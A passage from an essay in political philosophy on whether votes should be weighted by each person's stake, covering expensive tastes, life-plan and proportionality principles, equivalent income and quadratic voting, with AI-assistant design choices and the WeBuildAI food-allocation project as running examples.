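Richard Arneson defended preference satisfaction by proposing that people should have equal *opportunity* for welfare. As Cohen explains it, someone who knowingly cultivates an expensive taste, or gambles and loses, has had his opportunity and has no claim to more. A person's welfare is still measured by how well his preferences are satisfied, but others have to make up only the shortfalls that do not result from his own choices.

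Cohen agrees that choice matters, but he does not think welfare is the only thing people should have an equal chance at. He also thinks Dworkin is too hard on people whose preferences are expensive through bad luck. Some people feel the cold more than others and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be comfortable. Fred loves fishing and Paul loves photography, and fishing is cheaper only because its popularity brings down the price of the equipment. Dworkin's scheme gives nothing extra to Paul or to the people who feel the cold, because it classes their problem as one of preference. Cohen also imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. The man lacks no ability, but Cohen is sure that egalitarians would buy him the medicine. So even a count of stakes that ignored how loudly people complain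 would miss something if it left out suffering.

Scanlon doubted that choice matters as much as this. He thought a person's claim to help with an intense interest is equally strong whether she took it up deliberately or drifted into it through chance encounters. Cohen disagrees. If two people have the same expensive interest and neither can get rid of it, he has more sympathy for the one who acquired it without realizing than for the one who chose it knowing the cost.

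A believer whose religion burdens her with guilt is a harder case for Cohen. She may not have chosen her religion any more than her mother tongue, yet it would be odd to compensate her for the guilt. Cohen therefore revises his view to say that others should compensate a person for a disadvantage only if she did not choose it and would choose to be rid of it. The believer would not choose to be rid of her guilt, because she thinks she ought to feel it. The monument builder may qualify for compensation, because the price of stone is normally not part of what he values in the monument. Cohen adds that the builder would lose his claim if his god demanded a monument *because* it was expensive.

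Cohen admits that his view may leave political philosophy "up to our necks" in the problem of free will, though he thinks it helps that choices can be more or less genuine. Even apart from that problem, nobody organising a vote can investigate how every user came by every preference.

### Weighting a vote by the interests it touches

Angell and Huseby start from the right to vote, and leave more room for a person's own ranking than Scanlon does. Under their Independent Proportionality Criterion, the weight of a person's vote on a decision should be proportional to how much that decision affects her interests compared with other people's, and should not depend on her weight in other decisions. The effect on her depends on the number of interests involved, the harm or benefit to each, and how important each is to her.

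They mention these quantities but set them aside and give no formula for combining them. The simplest formula would multiply the importance of each interest by how far the decision affects it, and add up the products. Suppose a voice assistant is about to start cutting in after short pauses. For one user who stammers, phoning her doctor without help has an importance of 5, and the change damages it by 0.6. Relaxed conversation in the evening has an importance of 2, and the change damages it by 0.5. Her total is 3 + 1 = 4. A fluent user's only interest is saving time, which has an importance of 1, and a longer pause would damage it by 0.2. His total is 0.2, so her vote should weigh twenty times as much as his.

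On this reading, facts about the world determine how much the change damages an interest, and the person's own outlook determines how important that interest is. The organisers could count how often the assistant interrupts her, but they would have to ask her how much the phone calls matter.

Angell and Huseby would give the monument builder a heavily weighted vote on whether the town permits his monument, since few things are as important to him. Scanlon's standard would give the same interest less weight. Angell and Huseby do exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, because they assume any reasonable version of the all-affected principle must do so. Rawls similarly denied that the pleasure of discriminating against people should count in questions of justice.

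To support the criterion, Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which affects one person immensely and the other two only slightly. The votes below come from their example. The weights in brackets are illustrative, since Angell and Huseby require only that the person with most at stake has more weight than the other two together.

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
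|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (10) | No (1) | No (1) |
| B | No (1) | Yes (10) | No (1) |
| C | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (10) |
| **Equal votes** | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 2 |
| **Weighted votes** | passes, 10 to 2 | passes, 10 to 2 | passes, 10 to 2 |

With equal votes, each person loses the one decision that matters greatly to her and wins two that hardly matter. Weighted votes reverse this, so Angell and Huseby conclude that weighting gives people more power over their own lives.

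They concede that many real cases won't be so neat. If the person with most at stake in each proposal had a weight of 3 and the other two people had 2 each, every proposal would fail 3 to 4. That would be the right result by the same measure, because if all three proposals passed, each person would gain 3 on one and lose 4 on the other two combined.

Berndt Rasmussen's pub customers, who vote on sport, entry charges and smoking, are in the same position as A, B and C. But she defends weighted votes as a way to maximize well-being, while Angell and Huseby do not want to maximize anything, including autonomy. Taking the vote away from a few people might increase the autonomy of many others, but Angell and Huseby reject this because people have equal moral worth, which normally forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others.

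They also compare their criterion with the reverse rule, which gives a person less say the more a decision affects her. Almost nobody would accept that rule, but this does not count against equal votes, which give everyone the same say regardless of how much the decision affects them. The objection to equal votes has to rest on the table and similar cases, in which a decision could ruin one voter's life and barely affect another's.

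Angell and Huseby worry that the criterion might give the rich a lot of voting power, since someone with investments in many places has many interests. They answer that having a large sum of money at stake does not necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that other people have opposing interests in housing, recreation or the environment. They add that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life may therefore outweigh a billionaire with a large investment.

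This last answer again gives priority to the badly off, although Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account of stakes because it is tied to a theory of justice. They insist that a principle for distributing autonomy is not a principle of distributive justice. But the organisers of a vote would still have to judge how much autonomy each voter already has, which is hardly easier than judging how well off she is.

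### Life plans and the monument builder

Importance to the person is a vague measure. In an earlier paper, *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights* (2019), Kim Angell tried to say which interests matter enough to earn a vote at all. Angell argues that a person should have a say in a political community's decisions if and only if those decisions will actually affect life plans she has chosen autonomously, or will prevent her from forming or revising such plans.

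The principle counts only plans the person actually has, because losing an option she never took up leaves her free to choose another, so long as an adequate range remains. The plans must be central, meaning they organize many of her other choices. Being unable to get an education diminishes a person's autonomy, but being unable to buy a particular brand of ice cream doesn't. She must also have chosen the plans autonomously, which requires that she can reflect critically and fit means to ends, has a varied and meaningful set of options, and is free to carry out her choice.

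A life plan need not cover a whole life. Someone who never looks more than six months ahead would still have a say on tenancy law, because an overnight eviction would wreck her plans. Normally what matters is how she came to her plans, not what they contain.

Angell designed the principle to explain why tourists and small children should not vote. Donald, an American on a beach holiday in Mexico, has an interest in the opening hours of bars, but no central plan of his depends on them. Four-year-old Louise wants a driving licence, a paid job and a car, but is too young to have chosen these goals autonomously. The principle can also give someone a vote in a second country, as it may for a German who falls in love with Norway's Lofoten islands and slowly builds half her life there.

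The monument builder should have a say in any decision that would allow or prevent the monument, provided he chose his plan autonomously. He already has the plan, and a project for which he goes without proper meals surely organizes many of his other choices. It makes no difference that the project is a monument to a god rather than a model railway. But if his upbringing left him unable to question the plan, or gave him no real alternatives, he did not choose it autonomously.

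The principle gives the builder a say, but the town may still vote against giving him any stone. Angell takes no stand on how much his vote should count and means the principle to fit both equal and unequal votes. Suppose the town has money for either the monument or a food bank. Its hungry residents also qualify for a vote, because hunger can prevent people from forming plans at all. The principle puts the builder and the hungry in the same electorate, but it does not settle whose claim is stronger, which was Scanlon's question.

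Choice also has opposite effects in the two debates. For Cohen, a person has less of a claim on other people's money if she chose her expensive taste, while for Angell, a plan earns her a vote only if she chose it. These positions are compatible, because paying for someone's plan is different from leaving her free to pursue it. But a vote on how to spend shared money involves both, so the builder's choice helps him get a vote and weakens his claim to the money.

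Applied to the voice assistant, the principle would leave most or all of the ninety fluent users without a vote on the length of the pause, because half a point of convenience affects no one's central life plans. The ten people who stammer would have a vote if, for instance, their work or independence depends on the assistant. They would then win even against a million fluent users, whereas adding up stakes would favor the fluent users long before there were a million of them.

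This also shows a drawback of the principle, which gives no voice to people with small losses, however many of them there are. Angell accepts that some decisions may affect nobody's autonomy, but expects them to be rare. Even switching Britain to driving on the right would stop owners of vintage cars from driving them, and the expense would take money away from health care or education, but few of an AI company's rules have such wide effects.

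Counting only actual plans has another drawback. Someone who stammers may have given up years ago on any job that involves talking on the phone or to machines. She then has no plan for such a job that a change to the assistant could upset. To give her a vote, the organisers would have to show that her range of options was already inadequate and that the decision helps keep it that way.

Small children get no vote either, however much a rule about chatbots matters to them, so someone else has to speak for their interests. Angell (2024) later argued in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* that democracies have reason to give more voting power to younger members who are old enough to vote, partly because a decision can affect people to different degrees.

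### The same total for everyone

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, object to giving some people more total voting power than others. They think democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting, and ask why dual citizens should vote in two countries when most people vote in one. In one of their comparisons, summarized in Futility Closet's blog post *Ballot Measures* (2015), a Texan living in Pennsylvania can vote in both states and a native Pennsylvanian only in one. We would call this unfair even if it were legal. An idealistic remedy would be to let everyone vote in every election everywhere, which they concede is "pretty visionary".

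The rule that Angell and Huseby discuss under the name "Equal Quantum" is more modest. Anyone whose interests a decision affects may vote on it, but everyone has the same total amount of voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect her, according to how much she has at stake in each. Someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States might cast half a vote in each. (Quadratic voting also gives everyone an equal budget, in the form of credits.)

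This makes no difference for A, B and C above, because each has the same total stake. Each would put ten-twelfths of her vote on her own proposal, and all three would pass. The voting rules give different results when some people have more at stake overall. Suppose an AI company holds votes on three rules for its assistant. A blind woman who relies on the assistant for much of the day has a stake of 6 in each. A man who disagrees with her about rule X has a stake of 4 in it and none in the other two.

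| | Her weight, independent | His weight, independent | Her weight, equal quantum | His weight, equal quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 6 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Rule Y | 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rule Z | 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

She wins on rule X if her weight there is independent of her other votes. Under the equal quantum she loses, although she has more at stake than he does. To match him, she would have to put her whole vote on X and leave Y and Z to other voters. The equal quantum therefore gives a person less say in each rule when more rules affect her.

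Goodin and Tanasoca suggest that having more interests is like having expensive tastes for voting power. On this view, a rule that gives the blind woman eighteen units of weight and the man four indulges her just as an equal-welfare rule indulges the playboy. Angell and Huseby reply that voting power is not scarce across issues. If you have a say in one more decision than I do, and that decision does not affect me, I lose nothing.

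This is convincing for rules Y and Z, where the woman's votes take nothing from the man. It does not cover rule X, where her weight of 6 reduces his share from a half to two-fifths. Angell and Huseby can still say that she deserves the larger share because she has more to lose, but that repeats their argument for proportional weights and doesn't show that her extra weight takes nothing from the man.

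The comparison with expensive tastes also works better against some people than others. The owner of property in two countries, like the playboy, has many interests because of what she bought. Angell discusses a similar case, a superrich traveller whose luxurious life gives her a say in many countries. He thinks a principle of democratic inclusion need not correct unjust wealth, and that we can weigh democracy against justice separately. The blind woman did not choose her many interests. Cohen's distinction between choice and luck would separate her from the traveller, but neither the equal quantum nor independent weights depend on it.

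Angell and Huseby also object to what the equal quantum equalizes. It measures power over the world, so a vote in a powerful country uses up more of a person's share. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and start travelling to Australia, which gives them an interest in its border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert has already had more than his share of influence, so his vote on the border rules must count for less than Brita's, although the rules affect them equally. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism", an equal distribution that has lost its connection with people's control over their own lives. They admit that the illustration is somewhat speculative, since Goodin and Tanasoca don't say clearly how to measure a state's power.

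Angell and Huseby acknowledge in a note that the equal quantum has one practical advantage. People would divide their own votes, so officials wouldn't need to collect intrusive information about everyone's stakes. But nothing ensures that people would divide their votes by stake. A man outraged that a chatbot writes horror stories for other adults could put his entire vote on that issue, and his division would reflect how he feels about it compared with other issues. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca considers an alternative to weighted votes, in which voters do the weighting in their own thinking, or "internal deliberation".

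### Equivalent income

A measure can depend on a person's own priorities without depending on how strongly she feels. One example is equivalent income, which Fleurbaey has worked on with other economists. It compares people by the trade-offs they would accept.

The calculation starts with a reference level for something other than money, such as good health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with good health, she would consider exactly as good as her present income and health. Suppose a woman and a man each have 2,000 a month and the same illness. She would be just as content with 1,400 and good health, and he with 1,900 and good health. Their equivalent incomes are therefore 1,400 and 1,900, so the illness is equivalent to losing 600 a month for her and 100 for him. These figures would be the same even if he complained about the illness constantly and she never mentioned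 it.

Economists use equivalent income to compare living standards, not to weight votes. But the gap between a person's equivalent incomes under two options measures how much the options differ for her, so it can serve as her stake.

Equivalent income avoids the problem of the wine lover. If he and the man who is happy with beans have the same income, face the same prices and are both in good health, they have the same equivalent income, however distraught the wine lover is. The measure also fits Cohen's remark that egalitarians would not take Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, off the list for a free wheelchair just because he is happy. If Tiny Tim would give up a lot of money to be able to walk, his equivalent income is low, whatever his mood.

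Rich people can give up more money than poor people, so raw amounts favour the rich. Suppose a woman with 10,000 a month would pay up to 500 to keep a feature of an assistant, and a man with 1,000 would pay up to 200. Measured in money, her stake is two and a half times his. If we take the square root of each equivalent income first, as the theorem of Brighouse and Fleurbaey allows, her stake is about 2.5 and his about 3.3. As with their proposal, someone has to choose how much priority the poor should have.

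The monument is a harder case. Suppose the builder earns 1,000 a month and would live on 400 to get his monument built. If the reference is a finished monument, his equivalent income today is 400. He then counts as worse off than a man with 500 who wants no monument and struggles to feed himself, a result Scanlon thought we should not accept. If the reference is no monument, the builder's equivalent income is his actual 1,000, and he is twice as well off as the hungry man. We could leave monuments out of the calculation and count only health, housing and the like, but then we would be deciding which interests are urgent, as we would under an objective standard.

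The choice of reference point can also change who has the larger stake. Suppose a company can keep only one of two features in its voice assistant. One gives people who stammer time to finish speaking, and the other translates phone calls. A woman depends on the first and a man on the second, and each has an income of 2,000 a month. The woman spends 1,700 on rent and food, so she could pay at most 300 a month to keep her feature, but she would need an extra 900 a month to accept losing it.

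| | Most she or he would pay to keep the feature | Extra income needed to accept losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who stammers | 300 | 900 |
| Man who needs translation | 400 | 450 |

If the reference is an assistant with the feature, losing it reduces her equivalent income from 2,000 to 1,700 and his from 2,000 to 1,600, so he has the larger stake. If the reference is an assistant without the feature, keeping it gives her an equivalent income of 2,900 and him one of 2,450, compared with 2,000 each if they lose it. Her stake is then twice his, although neither person's preferences have changed.

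Fleurbaey has a reasonable defence of good health as the reference. If two people are in good health and have the same income, it seems right to call them equally well off, whatever they think about illnesses they don't have. It is harder to find a reference for an AI assistant. We might say that the normal condition is to be able to finish a sentence, which would make a patient assistant the reference for the woman who stammers. That reference gives her the smaller stake, because it counts only what she could afford to pay.

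## Quadratic voting: extra votes for those who care more

Equivalent income measures a stake by what a person would give up, but someone has to find out that amount for each person. Quadratic voting instead lets voters show how much they care by buying votes. One vote costs 1, two votes cost 4, and v votes cost v². Voters buy votes for whichever side they prefer, and the side with more votes wins. In the original proposal they pay in money, which the organisers share out among everyone. In a later version everyone gets the same number of credits to spread over several issues. Either way, people get extra voice by spending more on the results they care about, and no official has to judge how much anyone has at stake.

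### Why votes follow intensity

Suppose a voter values her side's victory at u, in the same unit as the price. Each vote she buys has a chance p of deciding the result, so v votes are worth about p·u·v to her. They cost c·v², where c sets the price level. She does best with the v that maximises

p·u·v − c·v².

Buying slightly more adds benefit at the rate p·u and cost at the rate 2c·v. She should keep buying until the two rates are equal, which gives

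v = p·u / (2c).

If p·u is 6 and c is 1, for example, she buys three votes, for a net gain of 18 − 9 = 9. Buying two or four votes would give her a net gain of only 8. If p and c are the same for every voter, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes.

Only a squared price has this effect. At a flat price per vote, anyone who valued a vote at more than its price would buy as many as she could afford, and everyone else would buy none. At a cubed price, a voter who cared nine times as much would buy only three times as many votes.

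In the voice assistant example, let u be the intensity each person reports, and set p = 2 and c = 1, so that v = u. (A probability cannot be 2. The number only sets the scale here, and a realistic p would shrink everyone's purchases by the same factor.)

| Group | People | u | Votes each buys | Price each pays | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who stammer | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 30 for the long pause |
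| Impatient users | 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80 for the short pause |
| Remaining users | 70 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 14 for the short pause |

The short pause wins by 94 to 30, as it did when the organisers multiplied votes by intensity. The payments total about 413, so if the organisers share them equally, everyone gets back roughly 4. Each of the ten people who stammer is then outvoted and about 5 out of pocket, while each of the seventy nearly indifferent users gains about 4.

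If everyone had valued the decision at their stake, the ten would have bought 5 votes each and the other ninety half a vote each. The long pause would then have won by 50 to 45. So quadratic voting can produce the weights that Brighouse and Fleurbaey want, but only if people are willing to pay in proportion to their stakes.

### Large electorates

The derivation assumed that every voter has the same p. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, examined this assumption in a model where each voter buys the best number of votes given what all the others do. Each of the N voters knows her own value for the outcome but only the distribution of the others' values. Lalley and Weyl found that p differs among voters, but proved that the expected loss from choosing the side with the smaller total value shrinks to zero as N grows.

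When the two sides are evenly balanced on average, the differences in p are slight, and people buy votes almost in proportion to their values. When one side is clearly ahead, its total would be small if each voter bought only a tiny number of votes, and a single determined opponent could cheaply overturn the result. In equilibrium, the leading side therefore buys just enough votes to deter every opponent except one whose value is very close to the most extreme possible. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist, and she buys far more votes than her value would suggest because her purchase decides the outcome. The chance that the electorate contains an extremist is roughly proportional to 1/N, so it is small in a large electorate, and the decision is still almost always the efficient one.

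The proof concerns what happens as N grows without limit, so it offers little assurance about a poll of a hundred users. It also defines success by the total of u, so it shows only that a large electorate will choose the option people would pay more for in total, which may not be the option that is better for them.

Quadratic voting has another problem in large electorates. Suppose a voter would pay £100 to win and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Under the formula, she should buy a twenty-thousandth of a vote. Hardly anyone would fill in a ballot for that, so those who do probably have other reasons, such as duty or wanting to make a point. *Who Will Vote Quadratically* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2017) argues that the number of votes people cast may then differ substantially from what the theory predicts.

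### Paying with money

If voters pay with money, u is willingness to pay. The economist Steven Landsburg defends this measure in *Quadratic Voting* (The Big Questions, 2018), a blog post about a neighbourhood voting on a street light. He would like to give people votes in proportion to what they would pay to influence the outcome, and thinks there are excellent reasons to treat that amount as the right measure of how much they care.

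But, as with equivalent income, measuring in money favours rich people, because a pound matters less to them. Suppose willingness to pay rises in line with income, and the ninety fluent users of the voice assistant earn a fifth more than the ten who stammer. Even if everyone valued the decision at exactly her stake, the ninety would now win by 54 to 50, although nobody's interests or feelings about the pause had changed.

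This bias does no harm when rich and poor people hold the same range of views, because each group would choose the same option on its own. It matters when they disagree. Suppose a change to an assistant would benefit 80 poor users but make 20 rich users each lose 1 unit of well-being, and a pound matters four times as much to a poor user as to a rich one. The last column shows votes as multiples of the number one rich user buys.

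| Gain to each poor user | Total gain against total loss | Better option | Equal votes | Quadratic voting with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 against 20 | no change | change wins, 80 to 20 | change loses, 2 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 against 20 | change | change wins, 80 to 20 | change loses, 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 160 against 20 | change | change wins, 80 to 20 | change wins, 40 to 20 |

Equal voting gives the wrong result in the first row, where a large group with little to gain overrides a small group with more to lose, and quadratic voting does so in the second, where the poor have more at stake in total but cannot afford enough votes to reflect that. Which method does better overall depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

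The squared price softens the problem, since a person who spends a hundred times as much gets only ten times as many votes. Organisers could also charge rich people more per vote, but they would then have to judge how much less a pound matters to someone with a higher income, much as Brighouse and Fleurbaey must for their function f. Some defenders of quadratic voting reply that redistribution is a job for taxes. They argue that under the best possible tax system, an extra pound would do society equal good in anyone's hands, so adding up willingness to pay would be harmless. That is a lot to assume of any actual tax system, and a voting rule also has to work when wealth is unequal.

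### Paying with equal credits

The usual remedy is to replace money with voting credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) traces this version to Posner and Stephanopoulos, who suggested giving every voter the same budget of credits to divide among several referendums. Wealth then has no influence. But credits are worthless outside the vote, so a voter has no reason to save any, and the number she spends on an issue shows only how much she cares about it compared with the other issues on the ballot.

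With a budget of B credits, and the same chance of being decisive on every issue, the best number of votes on an issue is

√B × (intensity on that issue) / √(sum of the squares of her intensities on all issues).

Here are three voters with 25 credits and two issues:

| Voter | Intensity on the two issues | Credits needed to cast that many votes | Votes with 25 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 3 | 25 | 4 and 3 |
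| Second | 8 and 6 | 100 | 4 and 3 |
| Third | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 4 and 3 |

The second voter cares twenty times as much as the third about both issues, but they have the same influence. Having a lot at stake on every issue therefore earns a voter no extra influence. Casella and Sanchez (2017) derive the same formula in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* and point out that the outcome is sure to be efficient, meaning that the side with the larger total intensity wins, only if voters' overall intensities are similar, as they may be when there are very many issues, or if we choose to measure everyone's welfare on a scale of the same length.

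In the earlier example, the blind woman has 6 at stake in each of three rules, and the man who opposes her on one of them has 4 at stake in that rule alone. If each spends 25 credits in proportion to their stakes, she casts about 2.9 votes on the disputed rule and he casts 5. She still loses, though she does a little better than under the equal quantum.

With a single issue on the ballot, equal credits don't show how strongly people care. Everyone spends their whole budget on it, so the short pause wins by 90 to 10, as it would with equal votes. Adding a second question helps only somewhat. Suppose the company also asks whether the assistant should sound more cheerful, and that everyone's intensity on this question is 1. With 25 credits each, the ten people who stammer put about 47 votes into the long pause. The twenty impatient users put 97 into the short one, and the seventy users who barely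 care about the pause add another 69. Those seventy bought only 14 votes when they were paying with money. They care little about either question, but they have as many credits to spend as everyone else.

Some defenders argue that this result is fair. In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl say that without payments it is generally impossible to find out the absolute scale of people's utilities, so there is no true total to aim for. They propose equal power instead, meaning that each person may impose the same burden on everyone else. They take the idea from Dworkin, who held that the resources a person uses should be measured by how important they are to others. A vote should therefore use up more of a person's voting budget on issues that matter more to other people. They then set each person's scale so that a little more power would be worth the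 same to everyone. If someone doubled all her intensities, her scale would halve and nothing would change. This ideal of equality is coherent, but it conflicts with giving people influence in proportion to their stakes, because it treats someone with a lot to lose on every issue exactly like someone with little to lose on any.

### What happened when people used it

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic voting with the standard way of asking how strongly people feel, a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". A market research company recruited registered American voters in February 2016. The researchers randomly assigned them to the scale (1,095 people finished), to quadratic voting with 100 credits (1,048), or to the scale followed by quadratic voting (1,055). All three groups gave opinions on the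 same ten proposals, including a higher minimum wage, a ban on abortion and equal pay for women.

People found the credits harder to use but thought more about their answers. They took about 132 seconds to vote with credits, compared with 102 on the scale, and changed their answers five times on average instead of once. In the group that used both methods, 13 percent gave strong answers to at least eight of the ten proposals when using the scale, compared with 7 percent when using credits. Many people who had called nearly everything important turned out to care much more about three or four proposals than about the rest.

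The researchers also asked which issues people wanted more information about, so that they could take action. About 42 percent of strong supporters wanted it under either method. But the scale puts all strong supporters in one category, whereas with credits the requests became more frequent as people bought more votes. The number of votes a person buys therefore helps to predict what she might do, which is close to intensity in Seth Hill's sense of willingness to make a sacrifice.

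Some answers were less informative. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some used up spare credits on issues they had no real opinion about. Participants also rated the experience slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5, and some complained that the budget kept them from saying what they felt.

Casella and Sanchez tested whether such votes would lead to better decisions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot, on bilingual teaching, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. Casella and Sanchez then randomly assigned them to one of two systems.

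One was storable votes, an older and simpler method in which voters can save votes on some decisions and use them on others, one for one rather than at a squared rate. Each person had one ordinary vote on every proposition and one bonus vote to use on any of them. The other was a simplified quadratic system. A person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or a single vote of weight 2, so concentrating her votes reduced their total weight. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

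None of the four results changed under either system, although on immigration the opponents' lead shrank from 136–130 in people to 124.6–124.4 in weighted votes. To see what might happen in other electorates, the researchers repeated the vote 10,000 times, each time drawing people from each sample at random, with replacement. They scored each system on a scale where 0 is what coin tosses would achieve and 100 means the side with more points wins every proposition.

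| | Simulated electorates where a minority won at least once | Average score | Score of majority voting in the same sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 30% | 98 | 94 |
| Storable votes | 35% | 85 | 71 |

Both systems did better than majority voting on average, but the differences in score were not statistically significant, and majority voting had left quadratic voting little room to improve. Under quadratic voting, 31 percent of the electorates with at least one minority victory ended up with fewer points than they would have had under majority rule. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent chose the single heaviest vote, while theory recommended it for only 24 percent. Laboratory results for storable votes were more encouraging. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people cast more votes when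 they cared more, and that the gains were very close to those predicted by theory even though nobody followed the theoretical strategy exactly.

In 2019 the Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank more than a hundred bills competing for money. Each member had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or one vote on each of a hundred, and a bill on equal pay for women came first. Researchers have since tried quadratic voting on the behaviour of an AI model. But Georgescu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the method had not found many real-life uses, and they blamed this partly on the original version's lack of a spending limit.

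### Were the heaviest spenders the most affected?

None of these studies shows whether people with more at stake bought more votes, because none compared votes with an independent measure of who stood to gain or lose. Quarfoot and colleagues recorded people's income and sex, so they could have checked whether low earners bought more votes on the minimum wage, or women on equal pay, but they reported results by party instead. In the Californian study, people's own sense of what was important determined both their votes and the points used to test whether the result was good. Each person had 100 points, so someone whose family depended on bilingual teaching and immigration policy counted equally in that test with someone unaffected by any of the four propositions.

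Some of the people with the most at stake were also unable to take part. Undocumented immigrants had the most to lose from the proposition on immigration checks, but they cannot vote on California propositions. In Colorado, the members decided how many tokens to spend on the equal pay bill, and most of the women whose wages it concerned had no tokens.

We expect spending and stake to overlap somewhat, since people usually care about what affects them. The overlap is weakest when people don't know about an effect or have got used to it. A housing applicant who has never heard of the AI model that ranks her would spend nothing on a rule about such rankings, while a man outraged by other people's horror stories might spend all his credits.

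Strong feelings can also help people with a lot at stake if others take up their cause. Suppose forty of the seventy nearly indifferent users hear about the problem and come to want the longer pause with an intensity of 2. If voters pay with money, the long pause now wins by 110 to 86. This result is better by the theorem's standard, but it depended on a successful campaign. A campaign against slow assistants could just as easily have added votes to the other side, and the ten users' stake would have been the same either way.

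### Interests, preferences and legitimacy

Defenders of quadratic voting sometimes conflate stake with intensity. In *Voting Squared* (2015), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl object that majority rule gives too little weight to people with stronger interests in an outcome. A few lines later, they promise a method that gives proper weight to "preferences of varying intensity". This assumes that people with stronger interests are willing to pay more, which does not hold for a poor person or someone who underestimates how a rule will affect her.

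Adding up votes also requires a common unit for how strongly people feel, and feelings have no such unit. A system can create one by treating one person's pound as equal to another's, if people buy votes with money, or by treating their budgets as equal, if they use credits. Both are decisions about how much people should count, and someone who cares about stakes can ask for a justification of either.

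The classicist Josiah Ober argues that quadratic voting has trouble meeting a requirement of democratic legitimacy, starting from the claim that citizens have equal interests in how public goods are distributed. If he is right about that, the proportionality principle itself supports equal votes, and a citizen who buys extra ones because she feels strongly gains power that her stake does not justify. The claim of equal interests is plausible for national defence or clean air, but it does not fit the voice assistant, where some people have ten times as much at stake as others.

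Another objection from legitimacy does not assume that people have equal interests. Citizens disagree about questions such as abortion or war, the state will enforce the answer on all of them, and no procedure can guarantee that the just side wins. So, the objection goes, everyone should at least have an equal opportunity to influence the answer. People who lose can then accept the decision more easily than if the winners had been able to afford more votes. This counts against buying votes with money, even when the rich and the poor want the same things, because the poor still have less opportunity. It has much less force against giving everyone equal vote credits. *Impartiality and Democracy*, a later philosophical article, makes a similar distinction and defends vote credits against the usual objections to trading votes, although it ultimately objects to political exchange.

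In *Quadratic voting*, a post on his blog, Posner replies to critics that societies can't ignore people with intense preferences and shouldn't want to. Nearly everyone feels strongly about something, he says, which is partly why majorities support courts that protect minorities, and he argues that quadratic voting takes such feelings into account better than courts do. This is a good argument against equal votes on every issue. It does not show that strength of feeling is a better basis for extra votes than stake, because courts that protect a minority usually ask what the law would do to its members, and someone can have a strong legal claim without being upset.

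A more practical defence of quadratic voting is that no one has to estimate stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights require someone to do so, and the people whose votes count for less may distrust the estimates. Casella and Sanchez stress that organisers can set up either of their systems without knowing anything about voters' preferences in advance. This is an advantage where officials know little or have interests of their own. It matters less for the pause, where it is easy to see who has most to lose.

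Voters can also avoid the rising price of additional votes by colluding. One person pays 16 for four votes, while four friends who cast one vote each pay 4 in total. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting, with or without a fixed budget.

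## Two experiments with unequal votes over an AI system

Under quadratic voting, voters decide how much influence to buy on each issue. Organisers can also give some people more votes from the start, as they would under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle. Two research teams have tried this with decisions about an AI system, but neither required the people with more votes to show that they had more at stake or cared more.

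### Choosing who gets donated food

412 Food Rescue is a charity whose volunteers collect donated food and drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Sending a donation to a nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but one in a poorer area may need the food more. Staff used to choose the recipients by their own criteria, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that this was unintended. Dispatchers tended, for example, to think of organisations they had sent food to recently.

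Over a year, Lee and colleagues helped donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to design an algorithm for these choices. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty rate, number of clients and weeks since the last donation, and said which should get the food. A program used the answers to estimate how much each factor counted for that participant, and produced a formula that could score any recipient roughly as the participant would. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the fifteen who compared the two models, ten chose the one learned from their answers.

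For each new donation, every participant's model votes by ranking all the eligible recipients. Under the Borda rule, a recipient gets more points the higher a model ranks it, and recipients are then ordered by their total points. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

The researchers did not choose the voting weights themselves. In a workshop and in later interviews, they asked participants whether each group's opinion should count equally. All but one said that it should depend on the group's role, and the researchers averaged the shares that people proposed:

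| Group | Share of the votes | Reason participants gave | What the reason appeals to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | They manage the operation and know most about the whole system | Responsibility and knowledge |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | Their opinions matter for whether donations are accepted | Need for their cooperation |
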